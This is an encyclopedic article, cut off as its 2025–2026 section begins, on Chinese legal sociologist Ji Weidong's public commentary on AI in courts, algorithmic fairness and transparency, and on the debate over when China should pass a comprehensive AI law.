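# Ji Weidong's public commentary on artificial intelligence and law

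## Who Ji Weidong is and where he addresses the public

Ji Weidong (季卫东, born 1957) is a Chinese sociologist of law at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Since about 2017, alongside his academic work, he has explained artificial intelligence and its legal consequences to general readers in interviews, newspaper articles and columns. His subjects include software in courtrooms, algorithmic discrimination, ChatGPT, when to legislate and, most recently, AI agents. China had no general statute on AI during those years, so a good deal of his commentary concerns a law that did not yet exist.

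### Training and posts

Ji received his first law degree from Peking University in 1983 and then moved to Japan, where he earned a master's degree (1987) and a doctorate (1993) at Kyoto University, according to his English faculty profile, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Ji Weidong*. He joined Kobe University's law faculty as an associate professor in 1990 and became a full professor in 1996, according to an older biography, Coursera's *JI Weidong 季 卫东*. In 2008 he resigned from Kobe and returned to China as dean of Shanghai Jiao Tong's law school, where he served as dean until 2018.

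Ji is a sociologist of law, a field that studies how legal institutions work in practice as well as the written rules. His early books dealt with constitutionalism, judicial reform and legal procedure, and one he published in Japan in 1999 won the first book prize of the Japanese Association of Sociology of Law. His Coursera biography, written before the *Asian Journal of Law and Society* that he edits first appeared, lists his fields as sociology of law and comparative law; his current faculty profile adds digital law. He turned to AI late in his career, and the first book on his list with AI in its title is an edited volume from 2020, *Legal Changes in the AI Era*. Books on the metaverse (2023) and on computational law and data ethics (2024) followed, but *Procedure and Argumentation* (2025) returns to the subject of a book he published in 2004. His remarks on courts reflect this long-standing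 interest in how legal decisions are reached.

Most of his current posts concern AI. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's Chinese profile, *季卫东*, lists him as director of the university's Center for AI Governance and Law and as head of the computational law branch of the China Computer Federation, the country's main professional body for computer scientists. Computational law studies legal rules and reasoning in forms that computers can process. He also co-chairs the board of the United Nations University's Global AI Network, sits on the council of the Chinese Judicial Research Society and advises the expert committee of Shanghai's national AI pilot zone. These posts, none of which is legislative, put him in regular contact with engineers, judges and city planners. They also make him an adviser to some of the people whose projects he discusses in the press, which is relevant when he is gentle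 with them.

### The outlets, and what each kind of piece is worth

Four news outlets are the most important sources for what Ji has told the public. The Paper (澎湃新闻), a Shanghai news site and app launched in 2014, has a general national readership and publishes long interviews with scholars. Wenhui Bao (文汇报), a Shanghai daily founded in 1938, has traditionally addressed teachers, academics and others interested in culture and ideas. Shanghai Observer (上观新闻) is the digital arm of Jiefang Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee, and its readers are more local and more likely to be officials. These three belong to the state-owned Shanghai United Media Group, so an argument that appears in all of them has still been published by only one owner. Caixin (财新) is a Beijing financial news group whose subscribers work mostly in business, finance and policy.

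Three texts by Ji can serve as dated markers:

- **2017 or later.** Ji, in *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal argumentation in the age of AI"), discusses software in the courts. This is a journal article for specialists. It acknowledges a national research grant numbered in the 2017 series, which sets the earliest possible date.
- **9 October 2025, printed June 2026.** Ji (2026), in *加速主義* ("Accelerationism"), examines the case for speeding up technological change at the expense of existing institutions. The text began as a talk at a University of Hong Kong forum on the legal philosophy of AI regulation. *Twenty-First Century*, a bimonthly of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, ran it in its commentary pages, apart from the issue's research papers.
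- **15 June 2026.** Ji's *智能体治理的复杂性与法律驾驭* (2026) ("The complexity of governing agents and how law can steer it") is a signed article in Caixin's opinion section, on AI agents and the need for legislation specific to them.

Only the last of these comes from one of the four news outlets. The record of what Ji said to ordinary readers is patchy for The Paper, Wenhui Bao and Shanghai Observer, and for the years before 2025 generally, so he may have spoken publicly in years that have no entry.

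A signed article is the best evidence of Ji's views, since he chose the words and the order of the argument. Caixin states beneath its opinion pieces that they represent their authors and not the company. However, editors commonly write the headline and the line under it, so the demand for a dedicated law on agents, which appears in that line of the Caixin article, may not be in Ji's words. An interview shows what he was prepared to say when asked, but little about what he thought most important, because the reporter picks the questions and trims the answers. If he doesn't mention liability in an interview, the reporter may not have asked about it.

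Reported speech is weaker evidence still, because someone else selects and condenses what was said. In the subtitle of the Hong Kong essay, for example, Ji asks whether accelerationism is a "Washington Consensus 2.0" for the digital age, a comparison with the free-market programme that international lenders urged on developing countries from the late 1980s. When the editors of *Twenty-First Century* summarised his argument in their note to the same issue (*編後語*), they mentioned Silicon Valley and the Trump administration but left out the comparison, even though they were sympathetic and had the full text. A journalist working from conference notes will usually leave out more. The essay also raises a problem of dating, because it was printed eight months after the talk, long enough in this field for Ji to have revised his opinion. The printed text is therefore safe evidence of his views in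 June 2026 but only probable evidence of his views in October 2025.

### Basic terms

A *black box* is a system that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot readily inspect or explain. *Xinmin Weekly* (2020), a Shanghai news magazine, explained in an issue on that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference that as engineers added layers to neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples), the path to a decision became so opaque that even the developers might not fully understand it. In one of the magazine's examples of odd failures, a network recognised a fire engine but identified the same picture as a sledge when it was turned upside down.

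*Algorithmic discrimination* occurs when an automated system treats some people worse without justification, often because it learned from skewed past data. The magazine's example was St George's, a London medical school, where a doctor wrote a program in 1982 to screen applicants. Its choices largely matched those of the human selectors, which the managers took as proof that it worked. It then emerged that the program marked down applicants whose surnames did not look white and deducted 15 points from those without a European name. The match with human judgement was a problem because a program that faithfully copies past decisions also copies the prejudice in them.

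*Algorithmic fairness* is the aim that automated decisions treat people justly, together with the tests used to judge whether they do. The choice of test can change the result. The St George's program did well when judged by its agreement with experienced staff, but failed when judged by how it treated equally qualified applicants with different names. Xinmin Weekly also cited a 2018 New York Times report that put face recognition error rates for Black women at between 21 and 35 per cent, a failure that a good average score across all users can hide.

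People disagree about what sort of problem this is. Xu's philosophical article on machine learning, *在伦理之前*, argues that dependence on data, bias and opacity are inherent technical defects, and that people should understand them as such before judging them morally. That seems right about the source of many errors. It is less helpful to a rejected applicant, who has a complaint about the decision whatever its technical origin, and lawyers are presented with that complaint.

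*Judicial AI* is software that helps courts find similar cases, draft documents or suggest outcomes. Both worries just described apply especially to it, because litigants are entitled to reasons. *Generative AI* produces text, images or other content, and became familiar through ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. An *AI agent* (智能体) does more than answer questions: it plans and carries out tasks with some independence. By mid-2026 agents were a consumer product in China. A photograph with the Caixin article shows engineers from a Tencent Cloud developer community installing the open-source agent OpenClaw free of charge for local residents in Hangzhou on 30 May.

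In the debate over when to legislate, a *comprehensive AI law* means a single national statute on AI, as opposed to separate rules for particular uses. The European Union has one. The *Collingridge dilemma*, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, but once they are visible the technology is hard to control. Chinese writers on AI often invoke it. Shen builds an analysis around it in *The Risks and Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, and *何以破解生成式人工智能监管的科林格里奇困境?* (2025) proposes addressing it by spelling out duties while allowing supervised trials and tolerating some mistakes. Those who fear that a harmful technology will become entrenched take the dilemma as a reason to legislate early, while those who fear guessing wrong take it as a reason to wait.

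### Chinese AI rules, 2017 to 2026

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, and many legal scholars responded. Liu (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, dated the surge in criminal-law writing on AI to that year and thought the plan's policy signal might explain it. Liu sharply criticized this work, arguing that too many authors combined "AI" and "law" at random, invented false problems, or mistook ordinary questions of applying existing law for new theoretical ones. Ji's public commentary on AI began during the same boom, and Liu's criticism is a reasonable test of it.

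Shanghai, Ji's own city, legislated on AI before the national authorities did. Its municipal legislature adopted the *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022), a regulation to promote the AI industry, on 22 September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT appeared. The regulation defines AI broadly, as the theories, methods, technologies and applications that use computers to simulate and extend human intelligence, perceive an environment, and acquire and use knowledge to get the best result. Its main purpose was to build a world-class AI industry cluster, led by the market and with "agile" oversight.

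The national timetable then appeared to speed up. In June 2023 the State Council put a draft AI law on its legislative plan for the year. Narrower rules came first, when the interim measures on generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They were China's first legislation devoted to the subject, as the law firm King & Wood Mallesons noted in *人工智能的法律探究* (2024), and they set compliance duties for providers and users of these services. That August, a group of scholars based at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also published a model AI law, a proposal without legal force. A second version and a competing scholars' draft were circulating by the time of the symposium *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The journal's editors wrote in their introduction that most academics now wanted legislation, but that its aims, structure and specific rules were still in dispute.

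No statute followed, and by 2026 official language had become more ambiguous. The policy briefing *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reported that the State Council's legislative plan for that year called for faster work on legislation "for the healthy development of AI", and for laws on data, computing power and algorithms. That wording could describe one statute or several. In April, MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported on an article in which Wang Hongyu, an official at the national legislature's drafting commission, set out a "tailored" approach. In June, the legal scholar Sun Xiaoxia still described drafting as a future step in *中國人工智能立法* (2026). On 31 July, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up an "Artificial Intelligence Law" by name, as IT Home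 reported in *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

Meanwhile, China kept issuing rules for particular uses of AI. On 8 May 2026 three central agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that cover 19 areas of use, including the judiciary, according to a University of Hong Kong notice, *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见* (2026). Measures on AI services that imitate human companions took effect in July. That month's digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, *人工智能月刊* (2026), also reports that the internet regulator had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a clean-up campaign. China could regulate without a comprehensive law, but it lacked common definitions and principles to tie the separate rules together.

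The courts have supplied part of this. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion of 24 articles on how judges should decide disputes involving AI. Sun Haoliang, a legal scholar who analysed it in Legal Daily's *规则转译*, describes a document that adapts existing law and creates no separate code:

- **Liability.** Fault is the default test unless a statute provides otherwise. Self-driving cars fall under product liability, while providers of generative AI normally answer only for fault, with a higher duty of care in medicine and finance.
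- **Removing harmful output.** A person whose rights a chatbot infringes need not supply a web address, as the older rule for online platforms in effect required, because the offending text does not exist until the system generates it. The provider may have to stop generating it or block the prompts that produce it.
- **Evidence.** If a company holds the relevant electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce it, the court may presume that the other side's claim is true.

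The evidence rule responds to the black box problem by putting the party that controls the records at a legal disadvantage when the system is opaque, though it does not make the system any more transparent. The court set no rule on the most contested question, whether training a model on copyrighted works counts as fair use, and left judges to build up experience case by case. Sun praises this as gradualism, but it leaves developers and authors unsure of their legal position for some time.

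Sun noted on 30 September 2026 that China still had no dedicated AI statute, and this seems not to have changed since. In October the state magazine Liaowang, in *AI立法地方探路* (2026), presented local AI legislation as exploring the way for later safety rules. On 2 November Chen (2026), in *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法*, reported that Yang Xiangbin, a justice ministry official, had argued that AI legislation should move forward, which suggests that no such law had passed. The national legislature's standing committee opened a session that day, and the drafts named in the headline of Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京举行* (2026) concern public-interest litigation by prosecutors and water. A bill ordinarily goes through three readings in that committee before a vote, so a comprehensive AI law will probably take some time to pass even if a draft appears soon.

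## Courts and algorithmic fairness, 2017 to 2021

No interview or newspaper article by Ji from these five years has been found. The only known sources for his views on courts at the time are two journal articles, so we cannot tell what he kept, simplified or dropped for general readers. The first was published in Chinese in 2018 and in English as *The Change of Judicial Power in China* (Ji, 2021). The second, "Legal argumentation in the age of AI", appeared in the sixth issue of the law journal *Faxue Yanjiu* in 2019.

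### Computer sentencing and the "robot judge"

Senior judges were enthusiastic about AI when Ji took up the subject. In *"Artificial Intelligence" Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative*, Cui Yadong (2017), the president of Shanghai's High People's Court, called AI an established trend in the justice system and described how the city's courts were building it into their work. Ji wrote against this mood, offering what he called "cold thinking" about the popular excitement over robot judges.

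His main example dated from 2006, when courts in Shandong province, led by the Zichuan District Court, began using software to calculate criminal sentences. Zichuan's president, Wang Jiandong, defended it by arguing that judges in a rural, mountainous area were often poorly qualified and abused their discretion. Ji took this defence seriously. Corruption and wildly uneven sentences had shaken public confidence, and he understood why people wanted a machine that applied the same standard to everyone.

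Ji also thought sentencing software suited a long tradition in Chinese law. In a 1993 essay on legal procedure, he had observed that the imperial codes fixed penalties in such detail that "our ancestors" might have designed automatic sentencing software if they had had computers. The codes restrained arbitrary officials by leaving them almost no choice, but Ji argued that procedure is valuable because it makes room for choice. His doubts about sentencing software therefore came from a view he had held for some 25 years.

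Ji wrote in the article that software can apply a rule to facts and match a case with earlier ones, but he did not believe it could decide which of two valid rules should prevail, or absorb the local knowledge on which a judgment often depends. He also thought Chinese law was poorly suited to software, because statutes are terse and rely on undefined words such as "reasonable", and local rules often contradict one another. He strongly supported software that saves judges searching and stops them overlooking things, but thought problems would begin once courts required judges to base their decisions on its output.

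Much of what Ji described was a forecast. In *热与冷* ("Hot and cold"), Zuo Weimin of Sichuan University found that legal AI in China received much attention in official policy and scholarship but was little used in courts, partly because the legal data were inadequate. If Zuo was right, few litigants had yet experienced the kind of courtroom Ji described.

### What a court would lose

Ji's 2019 article explains why he cared so much about discretion by distinguishing legal interpretation from legal argumentation. Classical interpretation is a syllogism in which the rule is the major premise, the facts are the minor premise, and the judgment is the conclusion. Computers handle that well. Legal argumentation begins when the rule allows more than one answer. The parties trade reasons, and a decision counts as justified once nobody has further objections. Ji takes the ground rules from the Japanese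 legal philosopher Inoue Tatsuo. Speakers have to defend only disputed claims, and only to the people who dispute them. Anyone who objects must give a reason, and both sides may rely on whatever they already agree on.

Ji accepts that judicial AI can make similar cases come out alike and judgments easier to predict. But its algorithms fix in advance much of the path from facts to decision, which narrows what the parties can usefully argue about and what the judge can decide. Courts adopt the software to remove personal bias, but they may end up removing the argument between the parties as well. He adds that if the algorithm becomes a black box, the search for complete objectivity turns into complete subjectivity, which he calls the paradox of algorithmic dictatorship. He does not say whose subjectivity, but presumably he means that of the system's builders.

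Some of Ji's supporting points are now out of date. He wrote in 2019 that legal dialogue systems reasoned poorly because they lacked common sense and could not grasp what words mean. In September 2026, Chen Bing and Xu Qidi pointed out in *人工智能司法应用须守住人本底线*, a commentary for the business news outlet Yicai, that ChatGPT had passed an American bar examination and a Chinese model had passed the national legal qualification test. Ji's worry about argument still applies, because people have more reason to trust a capable machine than a clumsy one, so it can pre-empt a debate more easily.

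### Like cases alike

Courts like case-recommendation tools because the tools are meant to ensure that like cases are decided alike (同案同判). Ji objected that large datasets can correct a bias in one judgment while preserving a bias that runs through the whole system. He added that China's judicial data were of poor quality and inconsistent in format, so a tool might keep repeating old mistakes.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a court has decided 100 theft cases of equal gravity, 50 against local residents and 50 against migrants from other provinces. Judges gave probation to 30 locals and 15 migrants and sent the rest to prison. A new tool finds the ten past cases most similar to the current one and recommends the sentence most of them received. If the tool treats residence as a point of similarity, six of the ten cases matched to a typical local ended in probation,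 compared with three for a typical migrant, so it recommends probation for the local and prison for the migrant. If judges always follow the tool, the probation rate rises from 60 to 100 per cent for locals and falls from 30 per cent to zero for migrants.

Outcomes within each group are now perfectly consistent, but the bias against migrants has grown. A judge inclined to imprison a local would see at once that the sentence was unusual, which is the kind of correction Ji has in mind.

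A tool that ignored residence would tend to recommend prison for everybody, because only 45 of the 100 cases ended in probation. That would treat the groups equally but leave locals worse off. It would also match only 55 of the past judgments, compared with 65 for the discriminatory tool. A court that tested software against past decisions, as the managers at St George's did, would therefore choose the discriminatory tool. In real data, a fixed address or a local employer could also indicate residence after the designers had deleted it.

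Ma Changshan (2020), in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度*, was more hopeful than Ji about technology in the courts but saw a similar limit. Ma thought judicial AI could promote formal justice but could hardly deliver substantive justice in difficult cases.

### Ji's remedy

A court cannot determine from the numbers above how often such thieves ought to get probation. Ji considers that a question of value, and he wanted to include such questions in the software without using it to settle them.

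The remedy is for legal experts to take part in and supervise the machine's learning, to catch avoidable mistakes. The system's designers should also leave room for interpretation and for the parties to argue face to face.

Ji wanted that argument in a form a computer could process, so he borrowed a scheme from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. It breaks each step into a claim, the relevant facts, the grounds, the proof and the rebuttal, with a measure of how firmly the claim holds. This approach treats a lawsuit as a series of permitted moves, such as conceding a point, citing a rule or withdrawing a claim. In the theft example, the migrant's lawyer could challenge the use of residence through one of these moves.

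Ji then catalogues values, beginning with the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller's eight requirements of good law, among them that rules be public, clear and not retroactive. He treats these requirements as ways of excluding arbitrary power. For more detail, he reprints 64 legal maxims collected by the German jurist Gerhard Struck, which include hearing the other side, dividing a thing equally when in doubt, and drawing lots if it cannot be divided. Ji admits that the list is untidy and that any such list is a subjective hypothesis.

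Values conflict, so those in the catalogue need weights. Ji suggests basing the weights partly on how often judgments cite a principle and how often it appears in the media and online. He also gives an example that treats legal topics as points in a network. It has six topics, lettered A to F here in place of his Chinese labels, and seven links: A–C, B–C, C–D, C–E, D–E, D–F and E–F. Ranked by number of links, C comes first with four, followed by D and E with three each.

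A second method, from the sociologist Phillip Bonacich, gives a topic more credit for links to well-connected topics. Each topic's new score is the sum of its neighbours' old scores, and the calculation repeats until the proportions stop changing. After one round, C has 8 points (1 + 1 + 3 + 3) and D has 9 (4 + 3 + 2). Ji's final table puts D and E at 1.00 and C at 0.89. This appears to be a slip, because 0.89 is C's score divided by D's after only one round, and the completed calculation leaves C, D and E tied.

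The slip does little harm to his case. The larger problem is that both methods measure how connected a topic is, not how much it should count. Weights taken from past citations also have the same flaw as the theft tool. If judges seldom mentioned equality when they sentenced migrants, equality gets a low weight, and expert supervision and open argument would have to catch the error. Ji reports no test of the scheme in a court.

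### The dispute over transparency

Shen Weiwei (2019), in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The myth of the algorithmic transparency principle"), argued that a simpler answer to the black box, making designers or users publish the code and data, is usually neither feasible nor necessary as a general rule.

On feasibility, Shen pointed out that disclosure can do harm. If airports published how they select passengers for extra searches, terrorists could plan around the method. Google once disclosed how it ranked web pages, and junk sites exploited the information until the company became secretive. Developers also invoke trade secrets, an issue in the American case of Eric Loomis, a defendant whom a program called COMPAS had rated as likely to reoffend.

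More fundamentally, Shen doubted that transparency was necessary. Most judges cannot read source code, and a system that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone reads it. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw, went unnoticed for two years in openly published code. Even when the rule is public, a defendant may wonder whether the court applied it. Shen preferred to hold those who use algorithms accountable for the results, with transparency as a supplement.

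The Chinese scholars whom Shen cites as over-optimistic do not include Ji, and Ji's article, which came out at about the same time, contains no reply to Shen. Ji's remedy also does not depend on publishing code. The theft tool supports part of Shen's argument, since it could list its ten cases beside every recommendation and still discriminate. But the argument is weaker in a courtroom than at an airport, because legal argumentation requires at least enough openness for a defendant to know that the tool counted residence and to object.

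In *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制*, a study of automated investment advice, Xu Feng (2019) accepted secrecy as the rule and disclosure as the exception, but held that people may still demand fairness. In Xu's view, they need a short account of an algorithm's assumptions, limits, logic and risks, backed by testing and outside supervision.

Legislation later moved partly in this direction. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires transparency in automated decisions that use personal information and lets people ask for an explanation when a decision seriously affects their rights. An Jincheng found the article too general in *算法透明层次论* (2023) and proposed a graded set of duties, from soft to strict. An also argued that rapid progress in explaining AI models had made openness more practical. This answers some of Shen's doubts about understanding but does not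 address the airport example.

Liu's charge that scholars of AI and law were chasing false problems was equally general, and Ji does not answer it in his 2019 article either. The charge fits Ji only partly, because sentencing software was in use and bad court data are a practical problem. Liu also complained that scholars were abandoning legal doctrine and presenting technical questions as theory, and this criticism applies more to Ji. Two of his articles contain passages that don't help a judge decide what to do with a software recommendation. The one on judicial power opens with a genetically engineered fluorescent rabbit and the approach of superhuman AI, and the one on argumentation treats mirror neurons, brain cells linked to imitation, as significant for law.

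### The rule that AI may only assist

Official policy now matches Ji's basic conclusion that AI should play an auxiliary role, although there is no evidence that he brought this about. Under the Supreme People's Court's December 2022 opinion on judicial AI, judges may use its output only for reference, and they make the decision and are responsible for it. Yoo's *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts* (2025) reports that Liu Guixiang, a judge of that court, repeated the principle and warned of bias and a lack of transparency. On 9 March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

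The rule settles who is responsible for a judgment but does less to protect the argument that Ji wanted to keep. Chen Bing and Xu Qidi point out that a judge who sees a suggested sentencing range may examine the case less independently, and that even sorting similar cases affects what the judge reads first. They would forbid courts from treating AI output as the only or decisive basis for a judgment, and would let the parties challenge any output that influenced it. They warn that human control must not be reduced to a judge signing a conclusion that a machine produced.

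## ChatGPT and the timing of legislation, 2022 to 2024

We have found no interview, article or talk from 2022 to 2024 in which Ji told a general audience what he thought of ChatGPT. We therefore don't know what he thought was new about generative AI, which harms worried him, how he expected it to affect lawyers and courts, or whether he then thought China should pass a comprehensive AI law. It seems unlikely that he said nothing publicly, since Shanghai hosts the World Artificial Intelligence Conference every year and a law professor with his posts there would receive plenty of invitations. Shanghai Observer and the English-language press are likely places to find his comments.

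His books do not fill the gap. His 2023 book is about the metaverse, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University's profile gives its subtitle as "virtual humans, crypto assets and innovation in the rule of law". These subjects were popular shortly before ChatGPT became the main topic of discussion.

His earlier and later writing is also not a safe guide to his position on timing. His 2019 concern about black boxes could support either an early statute with a general right to reasons or a narrow rule only for courts. His 2026 Caixin article is about agents, which were hardly a consumer product in 2023. The debate on timing is much better documented than his own position, but none of its arguments can be matched with a reply from him.

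### The Collingridge dilemma in Wenhui Bao

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google prompted an article in Wenhui Bao (2023) on 12 May 2023 that presented the Collingridge dilemma. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said he left to speak freely about the dangers of AI, which he thought might be more urgent than climate change, but he called the idea of stopping AI development naive. In an open letter less than two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.

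Liang Zheng, deputy head of Tsinghua University's institute for the international governance of AI, explained the dilemma to the newspaper. He said people had repeatedly escaped it by adjusting their rules as a technology developed. In his example, carmakers fitted brakes before cars reached a mass market, testing and certification came later, and engineers were still "patching" the car with airbags more than a century after its invention.

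Liang was less sure that this would work for AI, because the technology was moving too fast. A few months of training had improved ChatGPT more than years of earlier development, so a potential risk could become real within weeks. Wenhui Bao added that governments worried about the climate can at least cut carbon emissions, whereas with AI nobody seemed to know where to start.

The history of the car is less comforting than Liang made it sound. Society did learn, but the United States did not pass its main federal law on vehicle safety until 1966, some 80 years after Karl Benz built his car. By then about 50,000 people were dying on American roads every year.

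Liang's two examples, brakes and airbags, also suggest different timing for legislation. The need for brakes was obvious in advance, but airbags required a good deal of engineering and evidence about what happens to a body in a crash. Some duties on AI companies resemble brakes, because a legislature doesn't need to foresee much to require that a provider keep records or name someone responsible for complaints. Others are closer to airbags, such as a rule on how much a model may rely on its own earlier output. Separating the two makes much of the argument over a comprehensive law easier to follow, since a government could legislate on the first kind of duty early and leave the second until it knows more.

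The claim that nobody knew where to start was too pessimistic even in 2023. Training the largest models takes many specialised chips, which governments can count. In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The threshold was crude, but it gave officials something to regulate before they understood exactly what a model could do. Donald Trump revoked the requirement in January 2025.

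### The case for an early statute

The Chinese government had already moved quickly to regulate ChatGPT-style services when scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published their model law in August 2023. DigiChina, a Stanford University project, collected expert comments on the draft in its *Forum*. In the introduction, the editors noted that the new rules on generative AI built on existing laws. They thought broader questions about AI's role in society remained open, and took the plan for a national AI law as a sign that the government was beginning to think about legislation more holistically.

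The safety organisation Concordia AI arranged for the model law to be translated into English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2023). The law relies on a "negative list" of the products and services that pose the greatest risks, which a new national AI office would draw up. A company would need a permit to develop or offer anything on the list, but would only have to register other products and services after the fact. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products run, would have further duties, including publishing social responsibility reports.

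This is an ingenious answer to the objection that it was too early to legislate. Parliament could set up the office and the permit procedure without guessing which uses of AI will turn out to be dangerous, and the office could change the list as it learned. But most of the important decisions would be about what goes on the list. Depending on its length, the list could leave the industry nearly free or give officials control over AI research, and companies would not know which to expect when the statute passed.

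A second group of scholars published a rival draft on 16 March 2024. According to *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024), a note from the law firm Akin, seven law schools drafted it with help from other universities. The draft puts heavier duties on "critical" AI, which includes foundation models above a certain level of computing power, size or use. That gives companies more warning than an empty list, but someone still has to choose the level, and a threshold based on computing power can become outdated quickly as engineers learn to build equally capable models with less of it.

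The opening contribution to the 2024 symposium by Yang, Zhang and colleagues argued that safety and development are "dialectically unified", so the law should give them equal weight. Few people in the Chinese debate would disagree, but a legislator can't use this principle to decide what to do when a safety test delays a product by a year.

The symposium editors remarked that most academics wanted legislation, but their eight contributors included Zhou Hui, who led the team behind the model law, and Zhang Linghan, who led the work on the rival draft. People who have spent months writing a bill are likely to think one is needed. They may be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence of academic opinion than a survey of legal scholars would be.

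Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法* ("AI legislation"), gave a more concrete account of what was wrong with the existing rules. They found five problems:

- The aims were unclear.
- The structure of the legislation was incomplete.
- Nobody had settled which bodies should supervise AI.
- The methods of regulation were too rigid.
- The rules did not reach far enough, including to activity abroad.

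The third problem is probably the best argument for a statute. A ministry can write rules for the services it oversees, but it can't give itself authority over another ministry, and a general-purpose model that both drafts contracts and discusses medical symptoms falls under several ministries. The fourth problem is a much weaker argument for a statute. If regulation is already too rigid, putting more of it into national law, the hardest kind of rule to change, could easily make the problem worse.

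Xu and Zhang seem to have seen this. They recommended a law with a general part for common principles and a specific part for particular uses, and they wanted the strictness of regulation to depend on the setting. They also wanted a clear minimum safety standard, partly to protect companies. Xu and Zhang feared that without one, officials would treat everything as a security matter and innovation would suffer. The design is sensible, but it postpones the argument over timing more than it resolves it, because a legislature could pass the general part now and take years over the rest.

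### The case for smaller steps

Chinese regulators had already provided the best evidence for legislating gradually. On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they completed rules on "deep synthesis", meaning technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. The rules were mainly a response to deepfakes, but they expressly covered software that answers questions in conversation.

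In April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no provider of a large language model could guarantee. In the final version, published three months later, the regulator instead asked providers to take effective measures to make their output more accurate and reliable. It also exempted organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The regulator had thus corrected a serious drafting mistake before it took effect. If the same requirement had been in a national statute, the legislature would have had to amend it.

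Supporters of a comprehensive law can reply that the piecemeal method also had drawbacks in this episode. Regulators wrote two sets of rules for overlapping technologies in under a year, and companies had to comply with both. Each set was also tied to a type of product. Such rules work well for a deepfake app, but they always risk missing new types of product.

Yao Xu of Fudan University later argued for gradual legislation, calling for "moving fast in small steps" in an interview for Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). Yao observed that it can take ten years or so for a new thing's broader effects to become visible. A legislature that waited that long to regulate AI would be dealing with a technology that had already been replaced several times, so on this view it should pass a series of small laws instead of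 one big one. This position is easily confused with simply waiting, because both imply that a comprehensive law can wait.

By July 2024 the choice was familiar enough to appear in a general newspaper's conference report. Wenhui Bao (2024), reporting on a forum at that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, contrasted countries that had passed dedicated laws on a wide range of AI issues with countries that made separate rules for different applications or types of AI. Guo Yike, provost of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, argued at the forum for more international coordination and said that about 33 countries and regions had already made laws related to AI. The figure shows that many governments had acted, but it doesn't help much with the question of when to legislate, because a country could be counted for either a narrow law on deepfakes or a code covering the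 whole economy.

The European Union, the newspaper's example of a dedicated law, supports both sides of the argument. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 with no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT was released while legislators were still working on the text, and they added a chapter on such models before adopting the Act in 2024. Gradualists can point out that a carefully prepared bill left out the most important development in the field. But the bill also gave legislators a place to put the new rules, which they added within two years of ChatGPT's release.

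### What the choice depends on

Some invented numbers help show where the two sides disagree. Suppose a government can pass a statute now or in two years. It has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the wrong design if it acts now, and a 10 per cent chance if it waits. A wrong design does 10 units of harm a year for the five years the legislature takes to correct it. Each year without a statute does *h* units of harm.

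Acting now has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 × 5, or 20 units. Waiting has an expected loss of 2*h* for the two years without a statute, plus 0.1 × 10 × 5, or 5 units, for the smaller chance of a mistake. Waiting is therefore better if *h* is below 7.5.

Now suppose that the legislature can correct a mistake in one year. Acting now leads to a loss of 4 units and waiting to a loss of 2*h* + 1, so waiting is better only if *h* is below 1.5. The government knows no more about AI than before, but the case for acting early is far stronger because mistakes do less harm. This is why the negative list in the 2023 model law matters so much. If the list really is easy to revise, most of the objection from ignorance no longer applies.

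The other half of the Collingridge dilemma adds a cost to delay. If companies and users have become so attached to existing products after two years that changing course costs a further 10 units, then even with slow correction, waiting is better only if *h* is below 2.5. By contrast, where narrow rules already prevent most of the damage, *h* is small and the government can take its time.

Nobody in the debate put figures on any of this, which would have been hard to do. But judging by the numbers, general statements about the speed of AI seem to settle less than people on either side tended to assume, because speed makes delay more harmful and also makes a statute go out of date sooner. It would have been more useful to ask how much harm the existing rules were failing to prevent, and how long Beijing would take to fix a bad article in a new law.

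Officials were in less of a hurry than the scholars drafting bills. Akin reported in March 2024 that the government was still studying the ethical and safety issues, and that the complexity of the law left the timetable uncertain. According to MLex's undated report *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach*, a senior official of the national legislature accepted that AI needed regulation but saw no urgent need for a comprehensive law. In December 2025 Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice-president of China University of Political Science and Law, again called for AI legislation in Legal Daily, and MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) described the article as rekindling the debate.

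## AI agents, accelerationism and governance, 2025 to 2026

Ji's own views are much easier to follow from October 2025 onward. Over about eight months, he spoke to legal philosophers in Hong Kong about accelerationism, gave a keynote at Tech Week Shanghai on the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and wrote about AI agents for Caixin's business readers.

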